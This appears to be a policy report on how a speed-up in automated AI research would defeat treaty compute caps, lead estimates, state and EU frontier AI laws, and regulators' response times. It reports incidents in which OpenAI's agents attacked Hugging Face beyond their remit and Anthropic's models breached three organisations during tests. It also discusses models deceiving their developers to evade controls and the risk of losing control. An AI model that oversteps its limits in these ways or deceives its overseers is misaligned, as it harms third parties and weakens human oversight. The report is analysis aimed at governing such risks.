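To slow an explosion, countries would have to take chips away from research, and Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a rough estimate of how many. If a company lost three quarters of its chips, it would have a quarter of the compute for experiments and a quarter as many AI researchers, and software progress would fall to about a third of its pace. To bring a tenfold speed-up back to normal, the company could keep only about one eighteenth of its chips. If experiments and labour are close to perfect complements, as one of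 Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, smaller cuts would be enough, since a quarter of the chips would mean about a quarter of the pace.

A limit on total compute would slow automated AI research, but only a little unless the limit is very strict. It would also be expensive, because AI developers use the same chips to serve customers.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

Countries could instead keep the cap on training runs and lower it as software improves. At g = 3, they would have to cut it to a third every year. With a tenfold speed-up, they would have to cut it by a factor of 2.5 every month.

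Governments could hardly negotiate such cuts one at a time, but they could agree on a schedule in advance. They would need a good forecast of software progress, and the best data for that are inside the companies. METR had weeks of access to Anthropic's data and still gave a range from 1.3 to 3 for the company's acceleration. A schedule based on the low end would leave the cap too high, and one based on the high end would ban far more than necessary.

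Lower caps are also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a total that 1,000 H100s could reach in 12 days. Such a run is already far smaller than the projects for which Baker and colleagues designed their six verification layers, which use thousands of chips over several months. Smaller projects involve fewer people who might reveal them, and their power use can fall within a meter's margin of error. Of the six layers, chip security features and network taps are the most likely to work at that scale, but both need substantial further research.

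The draft treaty also forbids keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the limit had to fall threefold a year to keep up with software, it would drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

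Baker and colleagues agree that countries probably cannot hold a fixed limit indefinitely. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that defenders can study and use new abilities before everyone has them. If defenders need longer, countries could restrict chip manufacturing and perhaps algorithm experiments that use a lot of compute, though Baker and colleagues call this costly.

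### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want to prevent this erosion by banning the research that causes it. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. The limit on unmonitored chips is consistent with these thresholds, since sixteen H100s could do 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years of continuous use to reach 10^24.

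The cap of 10^24 FLOP is low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. It would have ruled out several models already public. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. Without the research ban, software progress that cut the compute needed threefold each year (g = 3) would bring a model of R1's quality under the limit in about 15 months.

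Coalition members would therefore outlaw research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, while exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Automation weakens that argument, because a government could run a forbidden project with a handful of trusted staff and thousands of AI agents, leaving inspectors hardly anyone to interview. The ban would be easiest to enforce before AI could do the research, and after that it would depend heavily on inspectors' ability to recognise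 research among ordinary uses of a model.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty, countries would give up benefits from better AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and a government could abuse its powers to track researchers and monitor computers. But they argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the treaty would. They also accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

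The draft agreement leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI. A country that broke the agreement could therefore quickly start a large training run. If countries dismantled the chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others time to intervene.

### Plan A

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast, the United States and China agree to hold back software progress but let compute grow, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. The agreement, Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

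The two governments begin by finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan's writers estimate sales records and other methods could locate 98.5% of them. The governments then move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side may audit, with monitoring technology that would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, report that the first verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that later equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

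Hidden chips are much of the reason the plan prefers to limit hardware. A covert project can learn a new algorithm from a published paper or a leak, but it cannot get more chips that way. A discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a covert project's compute, before allowing for the chance of discovery. Such a project could do 10^24 FLOP in about 11 minutes, so a low cap on declared runs would not restrain it. But *Plan A by AI 2040* describes a limit of five billion H100-equivalents for the United States alone in 2032, more than 3,000 times as many, and that extra hardware would keep the open projects ahead.

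Controlling software is the harder half of the plan. Companies may study new algorithms but must publish what they find, and the countries in the agreement decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this openness because outsiders could learn which research was dangerous and stop it.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that open publication has driven most progress in AI, and favors punishing researchers who spread new ideas. One of the plan's writers answers that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter raises a problem with secrecy. If only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient algorithm, either could run it without the other knowing. Publication does not solve that problem, but it lets other countries know what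 to look for.

Tom Davidson's main criticism of Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that it would make a later software intelligence explosion faster. Under the plan, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes such an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year without this growth would take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. A country that broke the agreement could also start using every banned algorithm at once.

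To prevent this, Plan A relies on the threat that if one country cheats, the other will destroy its data centres. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips also stop working unless the other country keeps sending encrypted messages.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation. At the 2033 speed, a three-day delay would allow as much progress as about two and a half months of an ordinary explosion. At the 2040 speed, it would allow as much as about five years. The cheating country could also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before the attack.

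Davidson's greatest worry is that the victim would choose not to attack. It would expect to lose its own data centres in return, and both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and much of their robotic industry to prevent a quick rebuild. He suggests that reliable AI systems might have to launch the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry.

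He proposes starting instead with a ban on new chip factories and data centres, while letting software improve slowly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who favours a similar plan, thinks severe limits on the supply of compute might give us 15 to 30 more years in many scenarios. The follow-up suggestions to *Plan A* also discuss arms control for chips, and acknowledge that a version of the plan that limited compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce.

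This alternative brings back the problem of the eroding cap, because hidden projects could copy the better software. Davidson would respond by tightening security and favouring algorithms that work only on very large clusters or particular hardware. He also accepts that AI may be easier to align if developers improve it with more compute, since they could use large models that reason in readable text. He is unsure which plan is safer, but thinks countries should begin with the one they can reverse. They can build more chips if they have too few, but a country that found it could not police a huge stock would have to destroy its own data centres and factories.

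## Estimates of who is ahead

Both sides in an agreement to slow AI would want to know who was ahead, and by how much, before giving anything up. A company deciding whether it could stop without falling behind would want to know the same. A developer six months ahead of everyone else could in principle spend five of them making its models safer and still be first. Anthropic's promise to delay if it holds a clear lead depends on this reasoning. Rivals also use these estimates to decide how worried to be. A country that trails by a few months may expect to catch up, but one that trails by years may decide it has to stop the leader.

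### How analysts measure a lead

Analysts can measure a lead in points, by subtracting the follower's score from the leader's on the same day, or in months, by finding how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. Epoch AI used both measures to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers.

Epoch estimates that the best open models were an average of four months behind the best models overall between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date when the best model overall was not clearly better than that day's best open model on its capability index. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch redrew its benchmark results at random many times and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5% of the draws. This test is generous, and the lag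 grew to six months when the open model's central score had to be higher than the earlier leader's.

The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch puts the frontier's recent progress at 14 points a year, which makes 8 points about seven months of progress. It is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same gap can therefore come out as four months or as more than eight, depending on how the analyst converts it to months.

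The estimated lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. This method measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is smallest. If the next open model took four months to arrive, the lag would reach 7.4 months by then. Epoch's average includes the lag on the days between open releases.

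The lag also varies by field, as the studies listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page show.

| Comparison of open and closed models | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, on the day GLM-5.2 came out | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch's broad index, generous test | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch's broad index, stricter test | January–May 2026 | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
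| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |

A developer can trail by half a year and still have a dangerous model. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison. In another study, Epoch found that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

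Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so the open-weight lag is also a rough guide to the gap between Chinese and American developers. The estimate is rough because companies in either country may keep better models to themselves.

Compute offers another way to estimate a lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark scores, and calls compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities. Individual models can still fall far from the trend. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though it labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 6 × 10^24, little more than a hundredth as much, and scored slightly higher.

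If software improvements halve the compute needed every 4.5 months, they explain less than a threefold reduction between those two releases. The rest may come from errors in the estimates, Moonshot's use of stronger models' outputs, or wasteful training at xAI. Compute is more useful for judging what a developer could do next than for ranking the models it already has.

### What a speed-up does to a lead

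If a follower is four months behind the leader and both progress at the same pace, the gap stays at four months. Now suppose the leader automates enough of its research to go five times as fast for four months, while the follower keeps to the old pace. The leader makes 20 months of old-pace progress and the follower makes four, so the gap grows from four to 20 months of old-pace progress.

An analyst who measured the lag by dates would miss this, because at the end of the four months the follower has the abilities that the leader had when the speed-up began, four months earlier. The table continues the example, with the leader returning to the old pace after month 4.

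| Months since the speed-up began | Gap in old-pace progress | Lag measured by dates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 20 months | 4 months |
| 8 | 20 months | 7.2 months |
| 24 | 20 months | 20 months |

The measured lag starts to grow only once the follower reaches the abilities the leader gained during the speed-up, and it takes another 20 months to show the full gap. A difference in points would show the gap at once, provided somebody had tested the leader's newest model. If the index normally rises 15 points a year, the gap would go from 5 points to 25 in four months.

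The follower may not have to do all that work itself. If it steals the finished model, it closes the gap in ability almost at once and also acquires the leader's automated researchers. The amount of research they can do depends on how many chips the follower has, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could soon fall behind again. If the follower copies the methods instead, it still has to train a model with them, which could take months.

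A company that is behind can also speed up by buying the leader's products. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. It also suggests that many people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models, and that if those models are better than OpenAI's internal ones, outside customers could gain more from AI than OpenAI does. These are guesses, but they show how releasing a model could shrink a company's lead. A company that wants to keep its lead therefore has a reason to withhold the models that outsiders would need to estimate it.

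### Why estimates fail in a jump

Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Companies with closed models also sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch can score a model only if it has enough public benchmark results. Its data list a Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. According to Todd, Epoch had not published an official score for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring either.

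Companies have held back models for years. The Indian Express reports that the data METR saw at Anthropic included an unreleased model from 2022. In 2026, an unreleased model can represent more progress than before. With unreleased models included, Anthropic's own index was rising by about 29 points a year, so an internal model three months ahead of the best public one would score about seven points higher. If that index has a similar scale to the one used to compare open and closed models, this would nearly double the eight-point gap between them.

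The actual gap is uncertain. The three-month figure is an illustration, and dprkay's reading of METR's chart suggests that two of the unreleased models were versions of public ones.

A company can also do more than its customers can with the same model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose rough impression is that AI companies devote about 10,000 times as much compute to their own models as ordinary users get. Anthropic and OpenAI looked about level on Epoch's index in November, but if one of them was running far more agents on its research, or getting more out of each, it could have been pulling ahead without any difference in public scores.

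A lead measured in calendar time also represents more progress during a jump. METR estimates that in the year to October 2026 Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier pace. A rival whose models were then as good as Anthropic's had been a year earlier would be 12 months behind by the calendar, but would have to make up 24 months of progress at the earlier pace. An official who heard "a year behind" in both 2025 and 2026 might not realize that the gap had doubled.

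A leader deciding whether to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to catch up, which depends on the follower's future pace. The leader cannot infer that pace from past scores if the follower is about to automate its own research.

### A lead as time for safety

A large lead is useful because it gives the leader time to stop training more powerful models, investigate signs of misbehaviour, improve its security and use its existing models for safety research. If it had no margin, rivals would overtake it while it did these things. Chan and colleagues accept that AI systems could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research, so each month of a pause could achieve more than it would have before.

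In the worked example, a fivefold speed-up extends the leader's lead from four months to 20. If the follower keeps to its old pace, the leader can pause for 20 months to do safety work before the follower catches up. If the follower also speeds up fivefold, the leader can pause for only four months, the same as its original lead. If the follower steals the model, the leader has no time to pause.

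The leader could also lose control of its own AI while building its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that running fully automated AI research at full speed would very likely lead to loss of control, because safeguards are unreliable even for current models and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. They also fear that officials who think defeat is unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. By comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

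People who think the risk of losing control is small, or that AI can do most of the safety work quickly, have good reason to value a large lead. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about fast automation, a company would gain that lead only after taking the greatest risk.

### A lead as a reason to attack

Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on how rivals would react. If one country gets far ahead and keeps control of its AI, it might be able to dominate the others, for example by locating their nuclear submarines or disabling their infrastructure. If it loses control, the others are also in danger. Either way, they have a motive to stop the project before it succeeds. A tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year, would make stopping it urgent.

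The United States seriously considered such an attack in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. A country would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs or model weights. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power and, as a last resort, use missiles. Because sabotage is much easier than protecting against it, a country that tried to build a decisive lead would expect others to disable its project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat could postpone superintelligence and discourage any country from racing for a monopoly.

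To stop the standoff from turning into a war, they recommend agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack would mean, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect the centres. AI inspectors might one day read a project's code on site and, to protect its secrets, report only whether the project was building a dangerous new model.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy but expects it to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently. It also warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If countries learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that such protection would be impractical, because burying a data centre could take three to five times as long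 as building an ordinary one, could bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and insiders. They also recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centres.

However, deterrence works only if rivals can tell when a project becomes threatening. They can see new data centres but may not be able to see faster research on existing chips. In the worked example, a rival that relied on dates would see a steady four-month lag while the leader pulled 20 months ahead, and would do nothing. Even a rival that suspected a jump would fall further behind while it looked for confirmation.

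A government can also overestimate a rival's lead. If it knows that a jump may not show up in public scores, it may assume the worst and attack a project that has no decisive lead, especially if it thinks it must act before the gap becomes too large. A leader that has paused could face the same attack unless it can prove it has stopped. Secrecy about internal models may protect a company's lead, but it also withholds evidence that could reassure a rival.

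Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of capabilities to other developers could help preserve checks on power. A short open-weight lag is reassuring in that respect, because more countries and companies would have systems near the frontier and less reason to fear the leader. But it would also give the leader less time for safety work and give more people access to dangerous abilities, such as those GLM-5.3 showed against Firefox.

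## Laws, regulators and the time they need

A government can use the law to deal with AI companies on its own territory, but it has to rely on intelligence, threats and negotiation when it fears a foreign project. Before the law has any effect, a public authority must notice a problem, establish the facts, find a legal power that fits, decide to use it and enforce the decision. These steps take time, and some of the delay is deliberate, because hearings and courts protect companies from arbitrary orders.

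### The laws in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union regulates it through its AI Act. The three state laws apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's rules for the most capable models generally start at 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed an EU Code of Practice that explains how companies can comply. The table draws on METR's (2026) comparison of these laws, which was updated in July.

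| Law | Start date | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline | Does it reach a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes, mainly through confidential risk summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yes, in nearly the same words |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Yes, on California's pattern |
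| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Disputed |

In December 2026, only California's law and the EU's are in force. All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU's Code, a company has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death.

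Large developers in the three states must also publish a safety framework and follow it. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which most duties begin. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

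Software progress weakens the compute thresholds in these laws, just as it weakens a cap in a treaty. Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscored Grok 4 with far less compute, falls below both the American and the European thresholds. The EU's AI Office can decide to cover such a model anyway. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes.

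### How long each step takes

The clearest measurements of delay come from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

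Legal deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report, 24 days after the attack began. New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut that to 12 days, but a tighter deadline could not have removed the nine days before OpenAI discovered the attack. SB 53's reporting rules require developers to notify only public authorities, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require them to tell the organisation their AI has harmed.

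Other companies took longer to notice. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026), so at least some of the breaches went undisclosed for three months or more.

California's law did not apply to the July attack, in the state's view. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), explains why. A "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

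- access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

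An attack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage can qualify only under the last of these, and lawyers could argue over nearly every phrase in it. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered any of the three state laws, or would have if they had all been in force. So finding a legal power can take time even after everyone agrees on the facts.

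The facts came out anyway because OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. METR published the findings of an outside investigation on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. That week, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53. If an amendment took as long as the original act, it would come into force in about August 2027, 13 months after the attack that prompted it.

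SB 53 became law fairly quickly. Its sponsors proposed it on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, the governor and the legislature negotiated over the RAISE Act after it had passed. The consultancy KPMG notes that the final version differs substantially from the earlier one. The governor signed it in December 2025, and companies have until January 2027 to comply.

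Regulators can also put off a decision. In 2026, American banking supervisors revised their guidance on the models that banks use and left out generative and agentic AI because it was "novel and rapidly evolving", as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out. Waiting is sensible if the technology will soon stabilise, but if progress keeps accelerating, the same reason for leaving it out will apply at every revision.

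Enforcement times are hard to estimate. Within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The accusation came quickly because the release and its safety documentation were public. OpenAI disputed it, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

The next table converts these delays into progress at the old pace, using the multiplication from the start of the report.

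| Step | Example | Time taken | Old-pace progress at twofold speed | Old-pace progress at tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | OpenAI links the July attack to its agents | 9 days | 18 days | 3 months |
| Reporting | California's deadline for an incident | 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| Establishing facts | METR's study of Anthropic, from first access to publication | 12 weeks | 5.6 months | 2.3 years |
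| Making a law | SB 53, from proposal to effect | 51 weeks | 2 years | 10 years |
| Starting audits | Illinois, from signature to the audit duty | 18 months | 3 years | 15 years |

The process can take less time than the sum of the rows, because an authority that already has a law can skip two of them, and officials can investigate while legislators debate. An authority with a suitable law would still need about 15 weeks for the first three rows. A regulator may need longer than METR's 12 weeks, because Anthropic had agreed to the study and two of its researchers helped.

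### Models used only inside a company

Automated AI research happens mostly on models that outsiders cannot see, so it matters a great deal whether laws cover internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill. It concludes that all four were built on product regulation, in which a company develops something, then sells it, and the risks come from customers' use.

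California and New York require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also review their safety measures before they release a model or use it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A company might give a model to a few dozen engineers, then to all staff, then let it control training runs, with no clear point at which its use became extensive. Developers must publish a safety report only when they make a model available to outsiders.

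Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is the closest American law comes to requiring an early report on automated research. In California the summary is due every three months, but the company may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing. If a model enters heavy use just after one summary, the state may not read about it until the next one, three months later. METR learned of three Anthropic models that finished training within a period of about three months, so one summary could cover several generations.

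The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose between summaries. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January, then retrains, connects to new tools and builds into other work every day through February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change looked important. Officials receive summaries rather than test results, and the laws give them no way to check a summary independently.

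Kwon and Casper's third gap is that regulators can often demand detailed information once they know a company has a system the law covers, but only the company knows about its internal systems. New York will make large developers register, and Illinois will require a similar statement, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without one. Registration identifies the companies but not the models they run. The proposed federal bill would let officials request code, training data and model weights, but it would forbid only the release of a noncompliant model, so a company could break the rules for years with a model it never released.

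Nuclear and drug regulators depend less on companies' goodwill than AI regulators do. American nuclear inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time, and drug companies have to submit trial plans before they test on people.

The EU's position on internal deployment is less settled. The AI Act covers systems that a provider puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, also treats a general-purpose model as on the market once the provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and another article exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up a company's commercial models should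 not count as scientific research. Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and calls the question open. Kwon and Casper rely on Pistillo for much of their reading of the Act, so the two papers are not independent support for it.

The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But a company doesn't have to submit its detailed report on a model's abilities until it is about to place the model on the European market. For a model that the company uses only internally, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

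Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before Illinois had passed its law and before the AI Office could enforce anything, and they studied the wording of the rules rather than how regulators apply them. Guidance or a court ruling could settle some of the ambiguities. They also acknowledge why the gaps persist. An AI agent that improves its successor is doing experimental research and ordinary work at once, so a broad rule could burden harmless experiments, while a narrow one is easy to avoid. Companies also have real secrets to protect.

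SB 53 protects employees responsible for risk who report a specific and substantial danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A worried researcher could sometimes alert the state on the day an internal model changed, without waiting for the next quarterly summary, but the state would still need the power to act on the warning.

### Federal action

The US federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. KPMG says it is unclear whether the government will challenge the three laws under an earlier executive order aimed at "onerous" state regulation. A successful challenge would remove the only US requirements to report on internal use.

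Federal measures have been quicker but voluntary. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with frontier models before release. The order gave officials no power to block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). A company may also have used a model internally before the review begins.

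On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The same day, Trump signed a separate order that mostly tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that this order puts no duties on companies but gave an adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. Congress would have to adopt that definition, and a narrower or broader one could change which systems existing laws cover.

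On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditor deadline falls 93 days after the signing, while SB 53 took 94 days to go from signature to full legal force. By avoiding Congress, the government saved the months that a bill would have needed, but it did not get companies to act much sooner after signing, and it cannot fine a company that misses a date.

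iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, describes the new federal Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead, and Trump rejects the idea of slowing development. A body with that purpose might notice an acceleration early and welcome it.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel can save days once a government knows about an incident, but a government cannot use it to share information that companies have not given it.

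### Why some emergencies move faster

Governments can act within days. On 10 March 2023, California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, a day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Federal authorities guaranteed all the bank's deposits two days after the closure. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model the next day and the United States followed on 13 March. In AI, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a leak of users' information. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about four weeks later.

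The authorities in these cases did not have to prove that something was wrong, because the damage was already public. Laws passed years earlier gave them the power to act, and they knew exactly who should receive their orders. The orders were simple, and officials could lift them later.

Only a few companies are at the frontier of AI, and regulators know who they are. An order to stop running agents that automate AI research would be short. OpenAI's own pauses in 2026 suggest that a company could carry it out, but outsiders would find it much harder to check compliance.

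States lack the legal power to intervene because their laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines. It is less clear whether the federal government has that power. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, that made developers report very large training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president could try the same law again, perhaps for more than reporting, but companies would probably challenge it in court. So the federal government might act within days if the president chose to, although the current president has said he won't slow AI down.

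Of the conditions for fast government action, visible damage is the hardest to meet, because faster AI research does not cause a plane crash or a bank run. Even where governments moved fast, they had been slow to act on earlier signs. Supervisors had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months, until a second crash. If AI progress were ten times faster, about three and a half years of progress at the old pace would fit between the two crashes.

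## How one jump could defeat several safeguards

Regulators, thresholds, compute limits and lead estimates all have delays of similar length, so one large speed-up could make all four safeguards late. A slow regulator would matter less if one of the others were quick enough to make up for it.

### Four delays side by side

The table shows how much progress occurs while each safeguard responds, measured by how long that progress would have taken at the old pace. The last column gives the speed-up above which the safeguard would come too late, assuming that the first sign of a dangerous ability appears when the ability is twelve months away at the old pace.

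| Safeguard | Speed-up 1 (the delay itself) | Speed-up 2 | Speed-up 5 | Speed-up 10 | Too late above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator using an existing law | 3.5 months | 7 months | 1.5 years | 3 years | 3.4 |
| Developer's capability threshold | 3.7 months | 7.4 months | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 3.2 |
| Estimate of who is ahead | 4 months | 8 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 3 |
| Treaty cap on training compute | 6 months (assumed) | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years | 2 |
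| New law | 51 weeks | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 1 |

The regulator's delay is the sum of the nine days OpenAI took to trace the July attack to its agents, California's 15-day reporting deadline, and the twelve weeks between METR's first access to Anthropic's data and the publication of its findings. The threshold's delay is the 113 days between Anthropic's models of 15 July and METR's review of them, published on 5 November. The four months for a lead come from the earlier example, in which a lag measured by dates began to grow only after four months. The six months for a treaty are an assumption, because no treaty limits AI training yet. They would allow three rounds of talks two months apart, roughly the gap between the September US–China summit and the two countries' next planned exchange.

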